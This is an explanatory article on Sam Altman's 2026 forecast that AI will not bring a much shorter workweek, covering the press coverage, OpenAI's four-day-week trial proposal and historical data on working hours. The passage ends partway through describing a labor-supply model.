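# Sam Altman's forecast that AI will not shorten the workweek

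## What did Sam Altman say about AI and the workweek?

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said he did not expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring the very short workweek that people have long hoped for from technology. TechSpot, reporting his remarks, recalled an early hope of the generative AI boom that most people would become productive enough to work fewer hours, presumably for the same pay. Altman thinks people will stay busy because they keep wanting more, measure themselves against each other and like to be useful. He was talking about a world that already has superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most able people at nearly all intellectual work, so his forecast does not rest on doubts about how capable AI will become.

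Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, according to the author's note in his *Startup Playbook* (2015). Ti Morse hosted the July interview on his podcast, *Relentless*, which consists mostly of long conversations with company founders. Morse (2026) released the nearly 70-minute episode on 25 July under the title *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup*.

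Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, led with Altman's statement that "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Altman expects that change to come gradually, with daily life still feeling normal as AI takes on one ability after another. This fits his forecast that AI will not shorten the workweek, since a gradual change gives people plenty of time to raise their expectations.

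Most press reports leave out Morse's question. ¡Hola!'s *Sam Altman has bad news for anyone hoping AI will lead to…* (2026) comes closest to including it. In that account, Morse wonders whether work produced by humans will still matter as AI does more, and Altman replies, "It won't feel like that", presumably meaning that human work won't feel pointless. As an example, he said people will still value cooking for each other long after robots can do it well. He also expected "lots of great jobs", though he thought most jobs would have to adapt more than seems reasonable. If that was the setting, Altman was answering a question about whether people would still have a reason to work, which may be why he talked about human motives and hardly at all about how working hours are set.

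### The argument in steps

Altman was speaking off the cuff, and the reasoning comes in fragments. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Technology has long promised people less work and more leisure, and "it has gone in that direction". People have more leisure than at many earlier points in history and, in many ways, a better life.
2. Even so, "we never get the promise of the four-hour workweek at mass scale".
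3. Wants rise with means. As people become able to do more, their expectations go up, and they think of new things to do, to create for each other and to want for themselves.
4. People judge how they are doing by looking at other people. Altman called this "a relative game", and he thinks that competing and wanting more drive the economy.
5. People also want to create things and to be useful to others, and that wish will outlast the jobs AI takes over.
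6. So the pattern will hold: "I don't expect AI to change that." People will be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be", they will complain about it, and "secretly we're going to be happy".

Altman begins by acknowledging that technology has given people more free time, but he says the gain has fallen far short of what was promised.

History alone would support Altman's forecast only weakly, because AI may differ from earlier machines. A power loom made a weaver faster, but a sufficiently capable AI might leave the weaver with nothing to do. His argument therefore depends on human motives, which have to explain why people stayed busy after earlier technology and also have to survive superintelligence. Altman seems to think they will survive because they belong to people rather than to their tools. Most of the disagreement about his forecast is over whether he is right about that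 and whether the motives are strong enough to fill a workweek.

These motives work differently, though. If rising wants keep people at work, hours depend on how much people value another purchase against another free afternoon, and that balance could shift as they get richer. If comparison keeps them at work, each person works long hours partly because everyone else does, and a cut that applied to everyone at once might not lower anyone's rank. Altman had already made the point about competition in August 2025, when he told the interviewer Cleo Abram that new tools might in theory mean less work, but that society is a competitive place (transcript in The Singju Post, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next*, 2025). A wish to be useful need not involve a job, since someone who cooks for friends or coaches a children's team can be busy and useful without being paid.

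That last case shows that Altman's argument shifts from the workweek, which ordinarily means hours of paid work, to being busy, which includes much else. If people had four-hour jobs and full calendars, his claim about the workweek would be wrong even though they were still busy, as he predicts.

Wanting things also does not necessarily lead people to work long hours to get them, because most employees do not choose their own hours. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Altman does not mention employers, unions or laws, and he writes as if a society's working time depended only on what its members want. TechSpot raises a different objection, that he assumes everyone has a satisfying and creative career.

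TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?* reports that around May 2026 Altman called OpenAI "roughly right" in the technological predictions it made when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic implications. A forecast about the workweek falls in the second category. He was referring, however, to his expectation that AI would have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. Having overestimated how fast AI would change work, he may now be more inclined to predict that things will stay the same.

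### Four hours, four days and "never"

Much of the coverage attributed a different forecast to Altman. TechRadar wrote "four-day working week" in its headline and ¡Hola! wrote "four-day workweek", though both articles later quote him as saying "four-hour". TechSpot wrote that he had explained why people aren't working "four-hour days", which would make a 20-hour week over five days. The Argentine business site iProfesional kept his four-hour week in its headline, *El dueño de ChatGPT explicó por qué no habrá semana laboral de cuatro horas* (2026).

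The phrase is familiar from the title of Timothy Ferriss's book *The 4-Hour Workweek*, and Altman uses it to mean a life with hardly any work. A four-day week usually means about 32 hours with no cut in pay. Someone who is sure that the masses will never work four hours a week can consistently expect them to work 32 before long, and even campaign for it. OpenAI called for trials of a four-day week in an April 2026 policy paper.

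The word "never" is another addition. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to…*, turned an expectation into a certainty and, by ruling out any "shorter" week, extended the forecast well beyond four hours. Altman did say "never", but he was talking about the past, saying that people never *get* the promised week. About the future he said "I don't expect", a phrase people use when they think they might be wrong. TechRadar erred in the other direction, reporting that he foresaw no change "for quite some time" and adding a "yet" in a subheading. Altman set no such time limit in the quoted remarks, and he was describing people who would still be busy after superintelligence.

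TechSpot and TechRadar made a smaller error in reporting that Altman said people now enjoy more leisure than at any time in the past. In the fuller quotation that ¡Hola! printed, he compared the present with "many previous points in history", which is a much easier claim to defend.

Love of work is at best one part of what Altman said, though TechRadar's headline gives "we just love to work" as the reason for his forecast. A wish to be useful comes close to a love of work, but a person can want to be useful and still dread going to work. Rising wants and rivalry don't require a love of work, since someone straining to afford a better house than the neighbors' may dislike every hour of it. The secret happiness is part of Altman's prediction about how people will feel once they are busy, and it would be odd to treat it as the whole explanation of why they are busy.

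Altman's forecast is fairly modest. He does not expect AI to reduce work to a few hours a week for most people, and he expects people to be busier than they had expected. He did not predict that they will work longer hours than they do today. His forecast is consistent with a 32-hour week, or with a slow decline in hours like the one he says technology has already produced.

The stronger claim in the headlines, that AI will not shorten the workweek by much at all, is a fair extension of Altman's reasoning, even though he did not quite make it. If people always want more and always compete, those motives should discourage them from giving up one working day as well as from giving up nearly all of them. Tangermann sees the remarks as part of a wider change among technology executives, who used to say that AI would free workers for the things they love and now say that it will let them do more.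 The stronger claim is also more interesting to test, because very few people expect a four-hour week.

### What counts as a shorter week

Testing the forecast requires distinguishing a four-day week from a compressed week. A four-day week, as the term is used here, cuts hours as well as days. A compressed week fits the same hours into fewer days, for example by replacing five eight-hour days with four ten-hour ones. The worker gets Friday off, but the employer can break even without anyone becoming more productive.

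With a real cut, somebody does. A worker's weekly output is the number of hours worked multiplied by productivity, which is output per hour. For 32 hours to yield what 40 hours yielded before, productivity has to rise by a factor of 40/32, or 1.25. Take an insurance clerk who settles 80 claims in 40 hours, two an hour. To settle 80 in 32 hours the clerk must manage two and a half an hour, which is 25% more. The required gain is larger than the 20% cut in hours because the clerk has to fit eight hours' worth of claims into the 32 hours that remain, and eight is a quarter of 32. (The sum works well for claims. It works less well for a night nurse, whose job is partly to be there.)

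Producing 40 hours' output in four hours requires a tenfold rise in productivity. If productivity grew by a steady 2% a year and people took all of the gain as time off, they would reach the four-day, 32-hour week in a little over 11 years and the four-hour week in about 116.

Altman rejects the assumption that people will take all of the productivity gain as time off. A clerk who becomes 25% more productive can settle the same 80 claims and go home on Thursday evening, work 36 hours and settle 90, or work the full 40 hours and settle 100. Altman expects AI to raise productivity and benefit more people even if they go on working the same hours, according to ¡Hola!. Senator Bernie Sanders argued on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2025 that the time workers save by using AI should go back to them and not be filled with extra tasks, TechSpot reports.

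The choice of average also matters. Hours per worker is the average among people who have jobs. Hours per person divides all the hours worked by the whole adult population, so it also falls when people lose their jobs. If 60 out of 100 adults work 40 hours a week, hours per worker are 40 and hours per person are 24. If all 60 cut back to 30 hours, hours per person drop to 18. If 15 of them lose their jobs instead, hours per person also drop to 18, even though the other 45 still work 40 hours a week.

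Both technology sites joked grimly about this. TechSpot said the promised cut in hours had come only for people laid off because of AI, who now work no hours. TechRadar cited a count of 124,255 employees who had lost their jobs in announced cuts at 252 companies so far in 2026, and joked that they had more free time than they had expected. Altman's reference to a workweek best fits hours per worker. But when he says "we're all" going to be busier, his forecast also covers the other 40 adults and the 15.

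## How does this fit with OpenAI's proposal for four-day week trials?

On 6 April 2026, less than four months before the podcast, OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed trials of a four-day week. Governments would give employers and unions an incentive to run the trials for a limited time, with staff working 32 hours at full pay. The trials should "hold output and service levels constant", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Employers should then "convert reclaimed hours into a permanent shorter week, bankable paid time off, or both".

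If output stays constant, staff take the whole productivity gain as time off, as the insurance clerk does by finishing the week on Thursday evening. With bankable leave, a clerk could instead keep working 40 hours a week, bank eight of them, and build up about two months of extra leave a year. Average hours over the year would fall, but the ordinary week would be as long as before.

The four-day week is one of what OpenAI calls "efficiency dividends", or ways to pass gains from AI on to workers. The summary in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also lists higher pay and better benefits, and CFO Dive mentions larger retirement contributions and help with the cost of health care, child care and elder care. If people always want more, as Altman thinks, many would presumably choose more money over shorter hours.

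In the passage on trials, OpenAI did not specify what the incentive would be or who would pay for it. This matters because employers compete. Suppose AI makes every insurance clerk 25% more productive. One insurer moves to a four-day week without cutting pay, and each clerk settles 80 claims a week, as before. A rival keeps the five-day week and gets 100 claims per clerk for the same wages, so its labor cost per claim is 20% lower. The first insurer may lose customers to the rival even though its own labor cost per claim has not risen, and an incentive that ends with the trial would not help it afterwards.

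OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces them. It invited comments and offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible grant recipients, according to an update that did not mention working hours.

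*The Participation Economy* (2026), a policy paper that OpenAI addressed to ministers of the G20 countries in September, does not mention the four-day week. In it, OpenAI writes that productivity gains "may show up as more output rather than fewer hours worked", because cheaper analysis, code and design could lead people and firms to take on more ambitious projects. This is close to Altman's forecast. OpenAI also suggests outcomes for governments to track, including wages, productivity and the number of new businesses, but not hours or free time. The paper links to the April ideas as options that others may adopt or reject. OpenAI has therefore not withdrawn its proposal for trials, but it did not urge the ministers to adopt it.

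### A forecast and a proposal

After the podcast, Tangermann wrote that technology leaders had "seemingly moved on" from the four-day week. A reader who remembers OpenAI's April paper might go further and suspect that Altman does not believe in the company's own proposal.

Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible. A 32-hour week is still far more than four hours, and Altman was forecasting what AI will do if nobody intervenes, whereas the trials are an intervention.

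Altman was describing life after superintelligence, and OpenAI presented its ideas as preparation for superintelligence, so it would not help him to say that he and the company were talking about different periods. OpenAI's policy and research teams developed the ideas, but Altman cannot easily disown the paper. He promoted the ideas on the day of release and compared them to the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s.

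Altman's reasons for the forecast raise a problem for the proposal. If people stay busy because their wants keep rising, a worker with a free Friday and a full salary may use the day to earn more, and so work as many hours as before. Rivalry could have a similar effect. Workers' pay would not fall when a trial began, but a neighbor whose employer turns the same productivity gain into a raise will soon be earning more than they do. These motives would not make a 32-hour week impossible, but they would make it harder to sustain, and a trial lasting a few months might end before the pressure showed.

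Altman's remark that people will be "secretly" happy weakens the case for the trials more. A government that pays employers to shorten the week needs some reason to think that workers will be better off. If people complain about being busy while secretly enjoying it, their complaints are poor evidence that they need more time off, and the government would be paying for something they only think they want. Altman could answer that people can also be busy and useful on a free Friday, which would defend the proposal but weaken his case for expecting long hours of paid work. Or he could say that trials are a good way to find out whether he is right about happiness, which would suit an exploratory paper. He made neither point in the remarks that reporters quoted.

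### Doubts about OpenAI's motives

Much of the early criticism was about OpenAI and hardly mentioned the four-day week. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected reactions for Fortune on the day OpenAI released its paper. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, objected that changes on this scale require a lot of political work and will not simply emerge. He called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", presumably meaning that talk of grand reforms can distract from the current lack of rules for AI companies. Leicht wanted the industry to put its political money and lobbyists behind the agenda.

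Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer documents. But he pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor has been OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee has lobbied against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored New York's AI safety law.

Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, had heard most of the proposal's ideas before, at nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. She did not think they were wrong, but she thought the proposal lacked a way to carry them out. The four-day week trials are a fair example, because the proposal does not specify the incentive for them. The political prospects were also poor. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, saw little appetite for AI regulation in the White House or the Republican-controlled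 Congress.

A writer at Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", or marketing copy in the form of policy, citing its plan to help workers start companies with AI. The four-day week is less obviously a sales pitch, though an employer that needs 25% more output per hour has a reason to buy AI.

Other readers distrusted OpenAI's interests but still thought the ideas worth discussing. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in how the debate turns out, but she did not consider that a reason to dismiss the paper. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* took much the same view.

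Goldman's article contains no reply from OpenAI, and Angelo reported asking the company for comment but printed no answer. The closest thing to a reply is Altman's comment to Axios, reported by The Next Web (2026), that the paper is a starting point and not a prescription. That partly answers Feliz, since a starting point can be unfinished, but not Leicht or Calvin, who were asking what OpenAI would use its political influence for. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a 32-hour week would give the company a specific proposal to support.

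### Altman's record on work

Altman has said for years that people will find new things to do, and for much of that time he also warned that AI would destroy many jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that he expected a productivity boom and "a lot of new things to do" that year. He said people can adapt to almost any change in the labor market within two generations, but worried that AI might bring change faster than that. By January 2025 he was telling the podcast host Adam Grant that "We always find new jobs", as Fortune (2025) reported.

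Altman gave the fullest early version of his July argument in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away", along with enough new wealth to make new kinds of policy possible. He thought people would "figure out new things to do and new things to want", that their expectations would rise with their abilities, and that they would still care much more about each other than about machines. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, he wrote, would think today's office workers had "fake jobs" and were playing games because they already had plenty of food. He hoped the jobs of the distant future would look just as fake to people today, and had no doubt they would feel important to the people doing them.

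The example of the farmer is a good answer to anyone who thinks people stop working once they have met their basic needs. It is less useful on the length of the workweek, because a job that exists to satisfy the person doing it could take ten hours a week as easily as 40. Altman relied on the same view of human nature that October, when he said he was willing to bet on "human drives being what they are". Futurism's *Altman Reality* quoted the remark with some impatience.

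In 2026, Altman lowered his estimate of the damage AI would do to jobs. In the TIME article *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, Schneid (2026) recalled that Altman had once expected some categories of job to be "totally, totally gone". Rogelberg (2026) reported that in February Altman said some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, while AI was in fact displacing other workers. On 26 May, he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference by video that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs and did not expect a "jobs apocalypse".

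Altman based his explanation partly on his own experience. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), he had let an AI system answer his messages under the label "this is Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself. He concluded that people care about dealing with people and that AI would not replace the human contact many jobs require. This is thin evidence about the labor market, since people who write to the head of OpenAI may be unusually keen to hear from him personally. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) had given broader reasons a month earlier: customers may want a human, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, and lower prices may raise demand enough for employment to grow.

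Altman kept part of the warning. In May he said that mass job loss had been a real risk "and it still may", leaving the sentence unfinished. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*, he wrote in July that he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far, and that he had not expected this.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, questioned the change. He told Schneid that Americans feel quite negative about AI and that the industry, Altman in particular, had responded by reversing its message. He found it hard to tell whether the forecasts had changed or only what the industry was saying. Schneid also noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. These suspicions are reasonable for the job numbers but apply less well to the workweek, because Altman was already predicting new things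 to do in 2023 and new things to want in 2025, while he was still warning about vanishing jobs. It is easier to suspect salesmanship in the end of his forecast, where everyone is secretly happy.

Since July he has talked mostly about starting businesses. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, he faulted his industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses instead of personal freedom and small companies. In September he told Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* that with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model "you can start and run a small business effectively". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) reports that he said in October that AI will upend jobs and that young workers should turn to entrepreneurship. As of early December, he does not seem to have returned to the length of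 the workweek. But his advice to start businesses fits his July argument, because founders largely set their own hours and may work long ones out of ambition or rivalry.

### Other forecasts

Several other executives expect AI to shorten the week. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, has forecast a week of three and a half days, and *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) gives his timescale as a few decades. With eight-hour days, people would work 28 hours instead of 40, so each worker would have to produce about 43% more per hour to keep output the same. Over 30 years, that is roughly 1.2% a year. If productivity grew by 2% a year, people would have to take about three-fifths of the growth as time off. The productivity growth in Dimon's forecast is unremarkable, but it is doubtful whether people would take so much of it as leisure. Dimon is also concerned about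 the transition. Angelo reported that Dimon wants government to be able to block layoffs caused by AI and has proposed incentives for companies to retrain workers.

Bill Gates has gone much further, suggesting that a two-day week could arrive within a decade. *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman says in 10 years' time college graduates will* (Fore, 2025) contrasts this with Altman's picture of graduates in well-paid jobs in space. A two-day week is 16 hours. To keep output constant, productivity would have to rise to two and a half times its current level in ten years, or about 9.6% a year, with nobody taking any of the gain as higher pay. Gates is counting on AI to produce abundance on a scale that earlier technology did not. Altman expects abundance too, so they differ mainly over what people will do with it.

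Eric Yuan, Zoom's chief executive, has suggested a three-day week, and the financier Anthony Scaramucci three or four days. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the week will probably fall to four days and that people will be busier. People can be "busier", as Altman puts it, and still work fewer days, since they can do more in four days than they used to do in five.

Schawbel agrees with Altman's forecast but gives a different reason for it. He runs a workplace research firm, has studied the four-day week for seven years and thinks trials show that it works, but he doubts that AI will bring it to the United States because employers decide what happens to the time AI saves. When staff can process three reports in the time that two used to take, he writes, a company rarely sends them home early and usually assigns a fourth. Mark Dixon, who heads the office-space company IWG, told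 him that businesses facing rising costs cannot pay the same wages for fewer hours. OpenAI's condition that output stay constant is meant to address this worry, but it does not protect an employer from a rival that keeps the longer week.

In 2018 Schawbel surveyed 3,000 employees in eight countries and asked how many days a week they would like to work if their pay stayed the same. Four days was the most popular answer, at 34%, followed by five days at 28%. Only 4% chose not to work at all, which Altman could cite in his favor. Because the question held pay constant, the survey doesn't show how many people would give up a raise for more free time, and Altman's claim about rising wants depends on that choice. But the survey is evidence against the idea that most people are content with their current workweek.

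A well-funded version of OpenAI's proposal might shorten the workweek if Schawbel is right that labor law, unions and company incentives decide how long people work. But if Altman is right about human motives, workers would not want the shorter week, and governments might have to keep paying incentives for as long as they wanted it to last.

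## Have working hours fallen as technology has improved?

The best-known prediction of a very short workweek comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, published in 1930 at the start of the Great Depression, he predicted that by 2030 people in advancing countries would live between four and eight times as well as they did then. He suggested three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, to share out the remaining work.

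Keynes based his forecast on compound growth. By his account, living standards had barely changed in the four thousand years before 1700 and had since risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States. He thought technical efficiency was growing by more than 1% a year, and an eightfold rise in a century requires only about 2.1% annual growth. He made his forecast conditional on no important wars and no important population growth. He regarded "technological unemployment", which arises when machines save labor faster than people find new uses for it, as a temporary problem.

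Keynes did not explain how people could live eight times as well while working only fifteen hours a week. British full-time workers averaged 47 hours a week in 1929, according to *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (2005), by the economic historians Huberman and Minns. If output per hour rose eightfold, someone working fifteen hours would produce only about two and a half times as much as before. To live eight times as well, they would need output per hour to rise about 25-fold.

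Keynes anticipated Altman's point that people judge themselves against others. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative ones, which people feel only if satisfying the need makes them superior to their neighbors. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs before long and then turn their energies to other things. He thought some people would still pursue wealth, but that others would no longer admire them for it.

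Keynes also thought, as Altman does, that people want to be useful. He expected everybody to need some work to be contented "for many ages to come", and he viewed the coming age of leisure with some dread because most of the idle rich seemed to him to have used their leisure badly. But he thought three hours of work a day would be enough, while Altman expects that AI will not shorten the workweek.

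### A century and a half of shorter hours

The table below gives average annual hours per worker. Unless marked OECD, the figures come from Huberman and Minns, who compiled data for 14 countries from 1870 to 2000. The more recent figures are from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, as reported in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table by the Japanese labor research institute JILPT.

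| Year | United States | Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,096 | 2,755 | 3,284 | 3,168 |
| 1913 | 2,900 | 2,656 | 2,723 | 2,933 |
| 1929 | 2,316 | 2,257 | 2,128 | 2,198 |
| 1950 | 2,008 | 2,112 | 2,372 | 2,045 |
| 1980 | 1,853 | 1,758 | 1,696 | 1,696 |
| 2000 | 1,878 | 1,653 | 1,463 | 1,443 |
| 2000 (OECD) | 1,880 | 1,526 | 1,465 | 1,542 |
| 2024 (OECD) | 1,796 | 1,512 | 1,331 | 1,491 |

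From the top row to the bottom, hours fell by about 42% in the United States, 45% in Britain, 53% in France and 59% in Germany. Our World in Data (2024) summarizes the change in rich countries as a halving, the result of shorter days, fewer workdays a week and fewer working weeks a year. The exact percentages depend on the source. The two sets of figures for 2000 are nearly the same for the United States and Germany but differ by about 100 hours for France and more than 120 for Britain, so most of Britain's apparent decline since 2000 disappears when the OECD numbers are used throughout.

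Working hours fell unevenly, with the steepest drop between 1913 and 1929, when the working year shrank by 15% in Britain, 20% in the United States, 22% in Germany and 25% in France. The American week fell from about 58 hours to 48. Better machines made shorter hours economically possible, but they are unlikely to explain why hours fell so suddenly in four countries at once. The campaign for an eight-hour day contributed substantially to the drop.

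Because employers were sharing out scarce work, the average American production worker worked 1,756 hours in 1938, fewer than the average American worker did in 2024. By 1950 the average for production workers was back above 2,000 hours, even though technology had not regressed.

Working hours in these countries diverged after 1950. Over three decades, annual hours per worker fell by more than a quarter in Germany and by 8% in the United States. The decline has been slow since then, according to OECD figures. Between 1985 and 2024, as personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread, annual hours fell by about 5% in the United States, 6% in Britain, 10% in France and 20% in Germany. JILPT recommends using the OECD figures to follow one country over time, but not to rank countries in a given year.

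Altman's forecast was about the workweek, which has shrunk less than the working year because people also gained holidays. Huberman and Minns count four days of vacation and public holidays for American workers in 1870 and 20 in 2000. In Germany the total rose from 13 to 42.5. The full-time American workweek fell from 62 hours in 1870 to 40.2 in 1960, and was still 39.7 in 1990.

Part-time work complicates the recent figures. Up to 1938 the series covers full-time production workers outside farming, and from 1950 it covers everyone with a job. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025), which joins the same early figures to a different modern database, describes the early figures as a good approximation of average hours in the past. Huberman and Minns tried both methods on Denmark and got results that differed by only 17 hours a year for 1950, but by 161 hours for 2000.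 By then, part-timers and women made up more of the workforce, and women working full-time had shorter weeks than men.

A country's average working hours can fall a lot while full-time hours stay much the same. German full-time employees worked 39.9 hours a week in 2025, down from 40.5 ten years earlier, according to osna.fm's *Full-Time Workers Log Fewer Hours While Part-Timers Increase Hours in Germany* (2026). The German average is low largely because of part-timers, whose share reached a record of nearly 40% that year, as osna.fm's *Germany's Part‑Time Employment Hits Record 39.9% in 2025, While Full‑Time Jobs Shrink* reports. In the Netherlands, where part-time work is also very common, the average week was 31.9 hours in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU working hours decline in a decade of shorter weeks across sectors* (2026). That is almost exactly a four-day week, but people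 who go part-time normally take a pay cut.

### Who does the work

All these averages leave out people without jobs, and who had a job changed as much over the twentieth century as the length of the week. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) estimated that the average American worker's week fell from 53 hours in 1900 to less than 38 in 2005. (Their 1900 figure is lower than Huberman and Minns's 59 hours because it includes farm and government workers, who made up 40% of the workforce and worked shorter weeks.) Averaged over everyone aged 14 and older, paid work fell only from 27.7 hours a week to 23.0.

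Most of the difference is due to women taking paid jobs. Between 1900 and 2005, men aged 25 to 54 went from 49.4 hours of paid work a week to 36.8, counting those without jobs as zero, while women of the same age went from 7.9 to 26.1. The age group as a whole did slightly more paid work in 2005 than in 1900. The decline came among younger and older people. Weekly paid work fell from 20.7 hours to 2.9 for people aged 14 to 17, and from 19.3 to 4.2 for people aged 65 and over. The estimates by age and sex are rougher before 1940, because Ramey and Francis had to infer hours from employment rates, but the changes are too large for this to matter much.

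Schoolwork replaced nearly all of the work teenagers gave up, rising from 6.3 hours a week in 1900 to 24 in 2005, averaged over the whole year. Retirement, however, did bring free time. Americans took much of the reduction in paid work as longer education and longer retirement, which people in mid-career may not notice in their own workweek.

Less paid work does not always mean more leisure, since people also cook, clean and look after children. Ramey and Francis calculated that Americans aged 25 to 54 averaged 32.2 hours of leisure a week in 2005, almost the same as the 32.5 hours in 1900. They started with the 168 hours in a week and subtracted 77 for sleeping, eating and washing, plus time spent on paid work, commuting, school and housework. In 2005 the average person in this age group did 31.3 hours of paid work, about three of commuting and 24.3 of housework. Women did 19 fewer hours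 of housework than in 1900, but men did nearly 14 more.

Among people aged 14 and over, leisure rose by less than four hours a week over the century. But Ramey and Francis estimate that an American born in 2000 will have almost 50% more leisure between the age of 14 and death than one born in 1890, with nearly all of the increase coming from longer life.

In *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), Aguiar and Hurst used surveys of how Americans spent their time to compare leisure in 1965 and 2003. They found that men gained roughly six to nine hours of leisure a week, mainly by doing less paid work, and that women gained four to eight, mainly by doing less housework. In the working-paper version, they compared the gain to an extra five to ten weeks of vacation a year.

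Ramey objected in *How Much Has Leisure Really Increased* that earlier researchers had missed subtle changes in how the surveys defined activities, and that these changes made a substantial difference. The two sides also classify activities differently. Ramey and Francis treat most child care as housework, and by their figures Americans aged 25 to 54 had two hours less leisure a week in 2005 than in 1960. But even a gain of nine hours is small compared with the 32-hour drop from the British workweek of 1929 to Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

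### Rich countries and poor ones

Another test is to compare rich and poor countries. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, collected household surveys from 80 countries, mostly from around 2005, and focused on the 48 with the most comparable data. Their figures include farmers, the self-employed and unpaid workers in family businesses, whom surveys of employers tend to miss. Adults worked an average of 28.5 hours a week in low-income countries and 18.9 in high-income countries. That gap is about twice the fall in American hours per person over the twentieth century.

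About three-quarters of the gap in hours per adult between poor and rich countries exists because more adults work in poor countries, and the rest because workers there work longer hours. Average hours per worker are higher in middle-income countries than in the poorest ones, then fall substantially in the richest. Farmers work similar hours everywhere, while service workers in low-income countries work 13.7 more hours a week than those in high-income countries.

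The 18.9-hour average includes retired people and students, many of whom do no paid work, so its closeness to Keynes's fifteen hours is weak support for his forecast. By a similar measure, Americans were already down to 24.5 hours in 1930.

The estimates of Bick and colleagues imply that when one country's output per hour is double another's, its adults work about 10% fewer hours. An eightfold difference would correspond to about 27% fewer hours, whereas Keynes's forecast required a cut of about two-thirds. For hours to fall by nine-tenths, from 40 to four, output per hour would have to rise more than four million-fold. This extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to serve as a forecast, especially since rich countries differ from poor ones in their pensions and schools as well as their technology, but it gives some idea of how far a four-hour week is from anything observed.

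Within most countries, too, people with higher hourly pay work fewer hours. In the richest countries this tendency disappears or reverses, and in the United States better-paid workers work longer hours.

### How much of the gain people took as time

Ramey and Francis calculate that American output per hour had risen to 9.2 times its level in 1900 and 5.6 times its level in 1930. Keynes was right about growth, which reached his predicted range well before his deadline despite a world war and a much larger population. At that productivity, a worker could produce in a little under six hours what took a 53-hour week in 1900. Americans instead worked about 38 hours a week and produced between six and seven times as much per worker as in 1900, taking some of the gain as shorter hours and most of it as goods and services.

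The record since 1900 is good evidence for Altman's premise. Technology has raised productivity nearly tenfold in that time, almost enough for a four-hour week, but the workweek has not fallen even to fifteen hours. His claim that people have more leisure than at many earlier points in history is weaker. Americans as a whole have more leisure than in 1900, but those aged 25 to 54 had about five hours less a week in 2005 than in 1980.

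Technology has shortened the workweek in the past. The full-time American week fell by more than 20 hours between 1870 and 1960. Altman was right that technology "has gone in that direction" and that the four-hour week never arrived "at mass scale".

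## Why might people who earn more per hour not work less?

A raise gives people one reason to work less and another to work more. A dental hygienist who works 40 hours a week at $40 an hour earns $1,600. If her pay doubles to $80 an hour, she can earn the same amount in 20 hours, so she can more easily afford free time. The tendency to work less for this reason is called the income effect. But each hour off now costs her $80 in lost pay instead of $40, and the tendency to work more because of this is called the substitution effect. Whether she works more or less depends on which effect is stronger.

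In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that an hour costs more as wages rise, so people schedule their time more carefully. The economist Alex Tabarrok summarizes this argument in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *When the Time Price of Leisure Rises* (2023). Travelers to poorer countries notice longer meals and a slower pace of life. People whose time has become expensive may hurry through their evenings and feel "much busier", as Altman predicts, even if they work no longer than before.

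### A model of the choice

A standard model shows what decides between the two effects. A person earning an hourly wage w picks the number of hours h that gives the highest value of

c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − ψh^(1+1/φ)/(1+1/φ), where c = wh.

The first term is the satisfaction the person gets from spending c, which equals their pay because the model leaves out taxes, savings and other income. The second term is the burden of working. σ (sigma) sets how quickly extra spending loses its value as the person gets richer, ψ (psi) sets how much they mind working, and φ (phi) sets how readily they change their hours. When σ is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the first term.

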